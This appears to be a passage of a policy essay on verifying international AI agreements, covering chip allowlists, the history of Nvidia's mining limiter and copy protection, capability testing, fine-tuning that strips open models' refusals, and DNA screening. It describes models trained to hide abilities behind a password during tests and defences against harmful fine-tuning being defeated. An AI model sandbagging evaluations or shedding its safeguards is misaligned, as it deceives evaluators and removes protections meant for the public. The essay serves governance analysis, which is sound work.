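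The letter says that modified versions of open models are "difficult to trace or reverse". This is the best argument for an allowlist, because a chip can block unapproved weights without any record of their origin. The letter doesn't discuss chip-level controls. Its objection to prohibiting open weights doesn't necessarily apply to an allowlist, since developers could still publish their models. But it defines open models as ones that anyone can modify and run on their own hardware, and a strict allowlist would end that freedom.

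Companies on both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models, and IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) reported that they were lobbying for more restrictions. OpenAI has since signed the letter. Its name appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy with more than 200 signatories, but Anthropic's does not. AMD and Intel have also signed, which is awkward for the 2026 essay because its plan relies on chipmakers agreeing to build the check. The 2023 proposal predicted that Nvidia would accept even burdensome rules if they kept competitors out.

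Small firms have the most to lose from a slow or expensive approval process. Two days before the letter, more than 200 start-ups wrote to the US government opposing an outright ban on foreign models, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. They warned that a ban would weaken American start-ups and create a monopoly among the largest AI companies. An allowlist is milder than a ban, but it could have a similar effect if only large companies could afford repeated tests or qualify for their own signing keys. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued more broadly that licensing models and monitoring their users would concentrate power in unsustainable ways.

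Governments could pay for the tests and set a deadline for each decision. They could also exempt universities, but students and staff would then have unrestricted chips, and one eight-chip server is enough to run V4 Pro with its safeguards removed.

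## Nvidia's mining limiter and copy protection as precedents

No government has yet made AI chips reject unapproved models, so the best evidence of how well such a rule would work comes from companies that limited what buyers could do with their products. In 2021, Nvidia began selling gaming graphics cards that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and ran it at half speed. Makers of DVD players, consoles and phones have tried similar controls for much longer, with mixed results.

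### Why Nvidia slowed down its own cards

Until September 2022, people could earn Ethereum by having computers race to find numbers that passed a mathematical test. This is called mining, and graphics cards were good at it. A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes each second, usually given in millions (MH/s).

By early 2021, miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reported that one top card could earn about $15 a day and that professional miners bought them by the pallet. On 18 February, Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the company's next card, the RTX 3060, would come with drivers (the software through which a computer uses the card) that detected Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50%.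 It also introduced a separate line of mining cards that couldn't display graphics. Nvidia later named the limiter Lite Hash Rate, or LHR.

Mining at half speed was less attractive but still profitable. An unrestricted RTX 3060 could make about $5 a day, so a card bought at its launch price of $329 would pay for itself in about 66 days. At half speed it would take about 132 days, or somewhat longer if the card used more than half as much electricity as at full speed.

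Nvidia didn't limit the cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep the old drivers. The RTX 3060 was new, so no unrestricted driver existed for it. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, a company spokesman said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. Smith and Cutress doubted this, noting that miners had to break only one driver to unlock every card. They compared the limiter to copy protection, which has a poor record.

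### How the limiter failed

The first reports that the limiter had been broken were false. In March 2021, several publications claimed that Chinese miners had defeated it, but The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* reported that none of the miners it asked had seen a working method.

Nvidia caused the first real failure less than a month after the card went on sale. It released a driver for developers and testers that left out part of the limiter (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). Cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew it, but people had already copied it, and it had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, most large miners used Linux, and some of the limiter's other checks still worked.

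Nvidia could fix the mistake only on new cards. Those shipped from mid-May did not work with any driver older than a version Nvidia released on 29 April. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that Nvidia had permanently altered tiny fuses in the new chips so that the chips would reject old firmware. According to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Nvidia began shipping three more models with the limiter in late May. Miners then recovered the lost speed in stages.

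| Date | Cards | Share of full mining speed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | RTX 3060 | About 50% |
| March 2021 | RTX 3060 with Nvidia's faulty driver | 100% in some set-ups |
| August 2021 | Restricted RTX 30 cards | About 70% |
| 7 May 2022 | Some cards, including the RTX 3080 Ti | 100% |
| 19 May 2022 | Two models with the limiter's third version | 90% |

The August figure comes from *NiceHash Officially Cracks NVIDIA LHR Limiter On Windows Linux Platforms*. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported that NiceHash, a mining software company, announced the full recovery in a tweet. The workaround raised the RTX 3080 Ti's hash rate from 85–88 MH/s to 117, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, though some owners of other cards saw no gain. Twelve days later NiceHash announced its result for the third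 version of the limiter, and TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) lists the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080 as cards with that version.

After the March mistake, the revised limiter held fully for about three months and partly for about a year. It worked better than its reputation suggests, but it may not have changed what miners bought. In PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*, one miner says he bought nearly 30 restricted cards because they were the ones in stock, and another mined a different coin, which the limiter did not restrict. NiceHash claimed that the limiter "did not discourage miners at all", but it had a commercial interest in that claim, and nobody has good figures on how many cards went to miners.

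In late February 2022, a criminal group called Lapsus$ said it had stolen more than a terabyte of data from Nvidia, including source code for drivers and firmware. It demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter, rather than asking for money, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022). Forkast reported that the group also tried to sell what it claimed was a way around the limiter. NiceHash announced its full bypass about ten weeks later. The timing suggests the stolen code may have helped, but miners had recovered most of the speed six months before the theft, so they may not have needed it.

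Ethereum mining ended on 15 September 2022, when the network began requiring participants to deposit coins instead of competing with computing power. Nvidia's next major driver, in October, removed the limiter without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). Users discovered the change by running tests. Removing the limiter did no harm because mining was no longer profitable with or without it (PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*). But a chipmaker could remove an AI restriction just as quietly, so a treaty that relied on such a restriction would need outsiders to check every new driver.

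### DVD and Blu-ray

DVD players went on sale in Japan in November 1996. Films on DVD were scrambled, and each manufacturer received a secret key for its players. Every disc carried hundreds of locked copies of the key to its film, and each player key unlocked one of them. If a manufacturer leaked its key, the licensing body could in principle shut it out by leaving the copy its key unlocked off future discs.

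The system held for almost three years. In October 1999, a small group that included a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, released DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs using a poorly protected key from a software player. Withdrawing that key would have achieved little, because the encryption was so weak that other programmers soon learned to unscramble DVDs without the key. Any computer with a DVD drive could then copy almost any DVD, including ones that went on sale years later.

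American law already banned such tools. Film studios won a case in 2000 against a magazine that had posted DeCSS on its website, but by then the program was on websites around the world, and Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003.

The companies behind Blu-ray and its rival, HD DVD, tried to learn from this. Their system had much stronger encryption, and the licensing body could revoke the keys of a compromised player without affecting other players. The first discs appeared in spring 2006. By December a programmer had extracted the keys to individual films, and in February 2007 another found a single key that worked on every disc released up to then. The licensing body replaced it on new discs, but someone reportedly extracted the replacement about a week before those discs went on sale. Revocation gave the studios a way to respond, which DVD had lacked, but it couldn't protect discs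 they had already sold.

The leak of the master key for HDCP, which encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen, did more damage. After someone published the key in September 2010, anyone could generate valid keys for new devices, so revoking the keys of individual devices became pointless. The signing key for an AI allowlist would be equally valuable to a thief.

### Restrictions that lasted

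Some console makers have done much better. Microsoft launched the Xbox One in November 2013, and for more than ten years nobody published a practical way to play pirated games on it. Strong hardware security was part of the reason. Microsoft can also ban a modified console from its online service, and new games often need current firmware, so an owner who keeps old firmware with a known flaw can't play them. Microsoft also let hobbyists run their own programs in an official developer mode, which gave them less reason to attack the console.

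Copy protection failed sooner on the Nintendo Switch, which uses an Nvidia chip. In April 2018, 13 months after the Switch launched, researchers disclosed a flaw in the first code the chip runs when it starts. That code can't be changed after manufacture, so every Switch sold by then was permanently vulnerable. Nintendo could fix the flaw only in new units, though it could still ban modified consoles from its online service.

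In 2021, a year after the PlayStation 5 launched, a hacking group claimed to have obtained keys for reading the console's firmware. Reading firmware makes it easier to look for flaws but doesn't by itself let anyone run pirated games. In *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, Schneier took the news as further evidence that no computer is hack-proof, particularly one that hackers physically hold.

A lock can also go uncracked for years without doing much to prevent copying. Hackers took nearly two decades to crack the security chip in Nintendo 64 cartridges, according to a reader of Smith and Cutress' article. But in the 1990s, pirates were already selling copying devices that used the chip in a genuine cartridge, so nobody had to crack it to make copies.

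Phone locks have worked better in practice. Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. When someone sets up an erased iPhone, the phone contacts Apple's server, which won't activate it without the previous owner's password. Officials in San Francisco reported about 40% fewer iPhone thefts in the following year. In 2019, a researcher disclosed a flaw that can't be patched in models up to the iPhone X. Tools for bypassing the lock followed, but phones unlocked this way often couldn't make calls.

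Policymakers have cited phones as a model for chip controls. Nvidia replied that optional features "controlled by the user" are different from a switch built into the hardware, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but the distinction is important because an iPhone's owner wants the lock to work, whereas an AI restriction has to work even if the chip's owner tries to defeat it.

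The online checks are also harder to apply to AI chips. A phone that can't join a network is worth little to a thief, and a banned console loses its multiplayer games, but an AI chip can run a downloaded model just as well offline. Its owner needs some other reason to connect it, such as a licence that expires, and can then attack the part of the chip that enforces the licence.

### How far the comparison holds

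The security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024) considers chip-level AI controls very similar to copy protection. He accepts that the iPhone's security hardware has largely resisted attacks, but expects attackers to invest far more in breaking an AI control because a successful break would be worth more to them.

Rohlf mainly asks whether the cost of an attack rises with the number of chips. It doesn't if the attacker exploits a firmware flaw, because one program can unlock every chip, as happened with the mining limiter. Giving each chip its own key could force an attacker to repeat the work for every chip. If extracting one key took $100,000 of laboratory time, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $1 billion, but unlocking eight would cost $800,000. An $800,000 cost would deter a hobbyist or a small company but not a state.

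Recognising the forbidden work would probably be harder for AI than it was for mining. Every Ethereum miner had to follow the same algorithm exactly, because the network rejected any other result, and changing the algorithm required the whole network to agree. AI programmers can rewrite their software whenever they like. In the comments on Smith and Cutress' article, Billy Tallis called determining what a program is for "an entirely different kind of problem" from preventing a processor from running above its rated speed, as Intel's locks do, because a chip can easily measure its own speed.

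The strongest reply is that Nvidia was protecting its gaming business, not enforcing a law. It had no inspectors and couldn't confiscate cards, so NiceHash could advertise its bypass openly. A government that broke a treaty's chip controls would have to hide the violation from the other parties. CNAS calls the first situation openly adversarial and the second covertly adversarial, and thinks tamper-evident chips may be secure enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. DVD copying shows why the visits are necessary. Copying tools were illegal in the United States, but nobody could check what people did with their discs at home.

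Data-centre chips are also easier to protect than gaming cards. Shops sell tens of millions of gaming cards a year and nobody records who buys them, while the world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, mostly in large buildings. Data-centre chips also cost more, so a manufacturer can spend more on securing each one. For example, 1% of the price is about $3 for an RTX 3060 and $250 to $400 for an H100.

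It is uncertain whether the extra money would buy enough protection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that the protection may have to withstand attacks by states. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* finds little evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice, and adds that AI chips are hard to seal because their cooling and fast data connections must pass through the enclosure.

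A failed AI control could also do more damage than a failed limiter. The thieves who took Nvidia's code in 2022 could at worst have helped people mine faster. If they had taken the keys to an off-switch, they might have been able to stop the medical scanners and air-traffic systems that use its chips, according to Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

The precedents are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a declared data centre, where inspectors could find out that someone had removed a control. They are most relevant to restrictions on privately held hardware. The 2026 proposal to put an allowlist in CUDA is the closest match to the mining limiter. It relies on new chips needing new software. Nvidia had the same advantage with the RTX 3060 and lost it within a month by releasing one faulty driver. CNAS would put controls mainly on data-centre chips and use them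 on gaming cards only in a limited form, if governments decide to restrict exports of those cards. But the owner of an undeclared eight-chip server, like the owner of a gaming card, can take as long as necessary to break the control, or download a tool from someone who already has.

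## Verifying capabilities and uses instead of compute

The owner of an undeclared server can usually defeat a control built into it, so an agreement might do better to restrict something other than the hardware. A capability rule limits what a model can do. It might forbid developers to release a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. A use rule limits what people do with a model, such as whether they let it choose military targets. A rule on physical steps covers the materials and services, such as made-to-order DNA, that someone needs to turn a model's advice into harm. It works the same way whichever model gave the advice.

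### Testing a declared model

Baker and colleagues give the example of a capability rule that would require developers to test how much each frontier model increases access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model on a large scale. The prover's weights have to stay secret during the test. The verifier's questions do too, because a developer who knew the questions could train the model to fail them.

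*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. The prover first commits to a hash of the model, then loads the model at the neutral site. The verifier's tests run there, and only the results leave the building. The prover can also supply training records to show that the declared data and code produced this model. Afterwards, the declared data centres must show that they are running weights with the same hash, either through taps and replay or through a cryptographic proof of which model answered.

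The verifier could use the tests to spy, for instance by checking whether a military model recognises a certain type of camouflage, which might reveal a weakness in the prover's defences. The prover would therefore want to inspect the tests, but the verifier needs to keep them secret. Harack and colleagues suggest giving assessors from neutral countries more access, or comparing the secret tests with public ones, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

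A prover could also cheat by submitting the real model after training it to perform badly at forbidden tasks unless the prompt contains a password. Testers often use fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities, but Harack and colleagues warn that this may not work on a well-locked model, because it might show no trace of the ability for fine-tuning to strengthen. Testers could instead train small models with the prover's algorithm on known data, use the results to estimate how capable the full-sized model should be, and investigate if it scores much lower.

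Even an honest developer can't be sure of finding all of a model's abilities, since users often discover new ones for months after a release. A test result is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do. Baker and colleagues add that a model can satisfy a technical rule, such as a maximum score on a particular test, without being safe in the way the rule's drafters intended.

### What fine-tuning adds after the test

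A company that keeps its weights private can deploy exactly the model that the verifier tested, but users of an open model can change it and switch off any filters that its developer supplied. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may also be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to measure this effect before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. OpenAI imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good reinforcement learning software and at least $1 million to spend on chip time, who couldn't build such a model from scratch. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, more than three times what DeepSeek used to turn its base model into R1.

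The researchers then trained the model further, as an attacker might. This reduced its refusals to almost zero without lowering its score on a test of graduate-level science. For biology, they collected specialist datasets and trained the model to search the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

Testing the released version of a model can be misleading. On one of the biology tests, which covered the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than the human experts, who scored about 20%. But it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had made a dataset to teach that skill.

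Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and it failed every exercise on a simulated network unless it received hints. The released model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which the model had already been trained extensively to overcome.

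The fine-tuned model did slightly better than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the rest. OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. According to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity, and the company released the weights.

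This was a serious test, but it can't establish a permanent upper limit on what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their tools simple. Someone with better data or methods could get more capability from the same weights years later, when OpenAI could no longer withdraw them. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and a rival government would be unlikely to accept that as verification.

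OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because researchers found it little more dangerous than existing open models. They had not fine-tuned those models in the same way as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. They also point out that several releases could each add only a little danger but together cross a dangerous threshold. An agreement would therefore need a fixed limit as well as comparisons with earlier models.

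Few developers have reported such tests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported one before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step. Results are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a common set of tests covering 21 open models and nine kinds of tampering.

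Worst-case testing would also make the neutral data centre much more expensive. Using 500,000 chip-hours on one model would occupy 1,000 chips for three weeks. The verifier would need good training methods too, and the best ones are often trade secrets of the developer being tested. With weaker methods, the verifier would underestimate what a skilled attacker could achieve.

### Making models harder to fine-tune

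Developers might be able to publish models that resist harmful fine-tuning. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats when training models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this as more than ten times the resistance of methods applied after pretraining.

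Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI had a less encouraging result after it filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data had not been reduced in this way, after giving both the same training against refusals. The two models performed about equally well on biology tests. Most likely, halving the text on a subject still leaves plenty to learn from, but the two filtering projects differed in too many ways to be sure.

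Filtering seems to work best when developers remove an entire field of science. According to Casper and colleagues, it does less to change simple tendencies, such as writing abusive text. It may also work poorly for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Even in biology, a filtered model could answer questions about threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. A private user could connect it to a collection of such documents, though nobody has properly tested whether it would use them as well as a model that already knew the subject.

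Other methods change the model after its initial training. TAR repeatedly simulates a harmful fine-tuning attack, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the model's weights so that the same attack would achieve less. SEAM changes the model so that harmful fine-tuning damages it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested both methods and found them easy to defeat.

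Developers often report that these defences withstand thousands of training examples or more, but outside testers have usually broken them with much less training. The table applies the reported step counts to DeepSeek V4 Pro, assuming 30,000 tokens per step (as in O'Brien's longest test) and 40% chip efficiency.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning it has withstood | H100-hours for the same on V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
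| Ordinary safety training or unlearning | Dozens of steps | Less than 1 |
| Best tamper-resistant training, tested by outsiders | Several hundred steps | About 3 (for 500 steps) |
| Filtered pretraining data | Up to 10,000 steps | About 61 |

These figures come from different models and attacks, and nobody knows whether the same number of steps would break a model as large as V4 Pro. But they suggest that even the best result would delay someone with an eight-chip server by less than a day. Collecting the missing training data might be harder than paying for the computing, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether this would be a serious obstacle.

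A model that nobody could fine-tune would also have drawbacks. Users couldn't correct faults they discovered, and Harack and colleagues note that testers couldn't use fine-tuning to look for hidden abilities. A developer who hid a forbidden ability behind a password would then be less likely to be caught. Ideally, the model would resist training only in a few dangerous subjects, but it isn't clear that this is possible.

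Capability rules therefore don't directly constrain a private user with one server, and they don't affect models the user has already downloaded. They could limit future downloads only if every developer of strong open models complied, including those in countries outside the agreement, because a single company that published an unfiltered model would make it available to everyone.

### Rules about use

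Harack and colleagues assessed which kinds of AI agreement countries could verify. They deliberately made the task hard by assuming that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that treaties will cover secret military and intelligence work.

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
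| Sharing AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits arise because a country that shares knowledge or chips has to accept that the recipient may misuse them. For data centres, Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could cover a few important sites in about a year and a more robust system would take one to three years. These estimates are optimistic, because nobody has yet built the neutral data centre their plan depends on.

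At a monitored site, the prover could declare in advance which model it would run, which subjects the model would refuse to discuss, and which customers could use the model for sensitive work. Checks could then compare a sample of real requests with the declaration. But rules on use are generally harder to verify than rules on development, because verifying them requires access to private conversations and even a small amount of use might be enough to help create a weapon.

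The same use can also be legal or illegal depending on who is responsible for it. A security company might ask a model to find flaws in a program so that the company can repair them, and a criminal might send the same request. A verifier that sees only the prompt and answer can't distinguish the two. It also needs to know who the user is and what they do with the answer, which usually means relying on the site's identity checks or on evidence from outside the data centre.

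Mobile weapons are even harder to verify, because inspectors can't keep them in a guarded building. A drone might pass inspection with an approved model and receive a different one in a software update the next day. Harack and colleagues consider several ways to prevent this, all with serious weaknesses.

A government could show inspectors that a drone's AI isn't connected to its trigger, or that its computer is too weak for full autonomy. But nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy devise countermeasures, so governments would be reluctant to allow the inspection. Even a drone that passed inspection could receive the order to fire from a remote computer. Special hardware might prove which model a drone had loaded, even from its wreckage, but this hardware doesn't exist yet and could take years to develop.

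Keeping records might be more practical. The military would store a log of each weapon's decisions and immediately give the other side a hash of it. Months or years later, the military would reveal the log to a neutral body, which could confirm that nobody had changed it. This uses existing technology and could deter some violations, but the delay means it would do little to reassure a government that feared an imminent attack.

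Devices can enforce simple rules on their own. Consumer satellite navigation receivers, for example, shut down above certain speeds or heights so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. A receiver can measure its own speed, but a weapon's computer would have much more trouble determining whether an attack was lawful. The check would also have to run on hardware that the military controls, and few armed forces would accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle.

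Private contracts that ban certain uses have a similar problem. Meta's licence for its open models prohibits military use, but the models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, according to Özcan and colleagues. Meta couldn't see who was running the models once they had been downloaded.

A government can make a use of AI illegal for everyone, including a person with one server at home. The law gives police grounds to act if they learn of a violation, and the threat of prison may deter some people. But there is normally nothing to inspect beforehand, because the server looks the same whatever its owner asks the model to do.

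### What inspectors could measure under earlier treaties

Arms control inspectors have had to tell similar weapons apart before. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had the same first stage. Inspectors distinguished the two by measuring neutrons from their warheads, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so their neutron patterns differed even inside their canisters.

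A trained model doesn't give off a comparable signal. Its hash identifies the file, as the neutron pattern identified the missile, but only if the owner lets someone compute it honestly. The hash also doesn't show how the model will behave. Help Net Security reports that researchers asked five language models to act as national leaders in simulated crises, and all five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Even the owner of a military model may therefore not be able to promise what it will do.

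The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer analogy for a ban on particular uses of AI. Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, so the treaty defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose. It lets countries hold toxic chemicals for industry, medicine or research as long as the types and quantities fit that purpose. Inspectors can visit a factory, compare its stocks and equipment with its declared business, and question, for example, a pesticide plant that holds more of a nerve agent's ingredients than it appears to need.

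Quantity is a much weaker clue with AI, because the same few chips can do harmless or harmful work. A very large cluster might look suspicious if its owner claimed to need it for a small task, but most owners of private servers could give a plausible peaceful explanation.

The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. Three-quarters of the governing council can block a request they consider frivolous or abusive. In principle, inspectors could search even a private laboratory. But the accuser has to know where to look, and no country used the procedure in its first 25 years, partly because governments feared the political damage from a search that found nothing.

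A similar power would be useful in an AI agreement if a defector revealed the address of a secret server. Inspectors would have to arrive before the owner erased the evidence, and erasing it can take seconds if the disks are encrypted and the owner destroys the key. Chemical evidence is harder to remove, since the breakdown products of nerve agents can remain in soil for weeks. Inspectors who found the server intact would still need to show that its owner had misused the model, perhaps using saved prompts or a fine-tuning dataset.

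A state can secretly break a ban that has no inspections, as happened with the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no working verification system. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Help Net Security attributes the long deadlock to the number of parties involved, the spread of research skills, and technology with both civilian and military uses.

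Biology resembles the use of open models. Small laboratories can do dangerous work with ordinary equipment, and a culture can grow from a tiny sample, much as a model can spread from a single file. The ban on biological weapons is still valuable because it makes them illegitimate and gives countries a reason to pass criminal laws. But it doesn't give other countries a reliable way to know whether a particular government is complying.

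### Controlling the physical steps

Someone who gets advice on making a pathogen still has to obtain biological material. One way is to order synthetic DNA from a company that makes it to specification. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. The company doesn't need to know whether the customer got the sequence from an AI model, a book or a colleague.

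Much of the industry screens voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, share a screening protocol and are often said to have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, though that is a rough industry estimate. A buyer who wants to avoid screening needs only one supplier outside the consortium.

Screening can also fail at companies that claim to do it. In a test published in 2024, researchers at MIT placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, with the FBI's knowledge, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. The pieces were not dangerous on their own and the suppliers broke no law, but the result suggests that screening is much less effective than suppliers' stated policies imply. Suppliers also can't easily tell when a customer splits a suspicious order among several of them, unless they share customer information.

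Better AI models may make screening harder by redesigning a harmful protein so that its gene no longer resembles the one in the database. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that existing screening software missed many redesigned versions. The team worked with the software's makers on updates, and the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the versions most likely to still work. The team tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would have been harmful.

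Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. In 2024, the Biden administration issued rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screened their orders. The rules didn't apply to privately funded buyers. In May 2025, Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

Benchtop synthesisers could open another gap, because they let a laboratory make DNA in-house, without a supplier reviewing the order. Their makers could build in the same screening and check who buys the machines, but owners might tamper with the software, as they might with a restriction on an AI chip. Still, there are far fewer DNA synthesisers than graphics cards, and they need special chemicals that suppliers could also monitor.

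Rules for other dangerous materials work in a similar way. The Chemical Weapons Convention monitors the ingredients of nerve agents. European shops can't sell the public certain chemicals that can be used in home-made bombs, and must report suspicious purchases to the authorities within 24 hours. A country that wants nuclear weapons needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which an AI model can't supply.

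These controls can stop a private user with one server, even if nobody knows that the server exists. They also apply to people who don't use AI, so governments would have good reasons to strengthen them even without an AI agreement. An agreement could still help by requiring every member to screen DNA orders, since buyers can otherwise order from a supplier in a country that doesn't screen them.

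Cyberattacks have no equivalent step, because an attacker can find a flaw, write a program and send it to the victim using only computers and an internet connection. Harack and colleagues say that a reliable agreement about creating cyberweapons is infeasible because countries can develop and stockpile them in secret. The remaining option is to make targets harder to attack, for example by finding and repairing flaws before criminals find them. Defenders may have a temporary advantage, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was far behind GPT-6 Astra on ExploitGym, but they can use it only if they have access to the stronger model and install the repairs in time.

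## Treaties that cap training and leave small-scale use unverified

People who draft AI treaties mostly accept that inspectors would struggle to catch someone running a downloaded model on one undeclared server, so they concentrate on preventing more capable models and leave small-scale use of existing ones alone. MIRI's draft sets exact numerical limits, so one can calculate what the exemption for small-scale use permits and how soon better algorithms would make it too generous.

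### Five designs compared

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Plan A, presented in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (2026), would slow progress instead. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

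Three more proposals date from 2025, one from Anthony Aguirre, one from Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and one from Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The table compares the main controls in all five proposals, using Astral Codex Ten's account for Plan A and Koopmanschap and Barten's inventory of measures for these three.

| Design | Controls on training | Tracking of chips | Search for hidden chips |
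|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Ban above 10^24 FLOP; monitoring from 10^22; ban on post-training above 10^23 | From the factory to declared sites | Satellites, power data, interviews, whistleblowers, challenge inspections |
| Plan A | Shared ceiling that rises over time; public record of training runs; no new open-weight models after 2030 | Registration of factories, buyers and data centres | Large sites and customer records |
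| Aguirre | Approval in advance; cryptographic proof of training | Production tracking and a location registry | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | Approval in advance; licences for developers or users | Location registry | Satellites, aircraft and power data |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chips that need a licence; on-site inspectors | Production tracking and limits on output | Challenge inspections |

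MIRI chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability requires, according to its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. In MIRI's commentary, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must be reported but don't need approval. The treaty text is stricter and requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

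The ban would apply to new training, so people could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and many had public weights. MIRI considers it infeasible to stop people from using those, but feasible to prevent large modifications. Its draft therefore treats any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, which it caps at 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining took about nine times as much compute as the ban allows, so nobody could legally repeat it, but anyone with the weights could run the model.

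Under Plan A, the United States and China would not search for existing open models either, but after 2030 they would stop large companies from producing new ones. Companies would have to publish their research instead, so that others with enough compute could build comparable systems.

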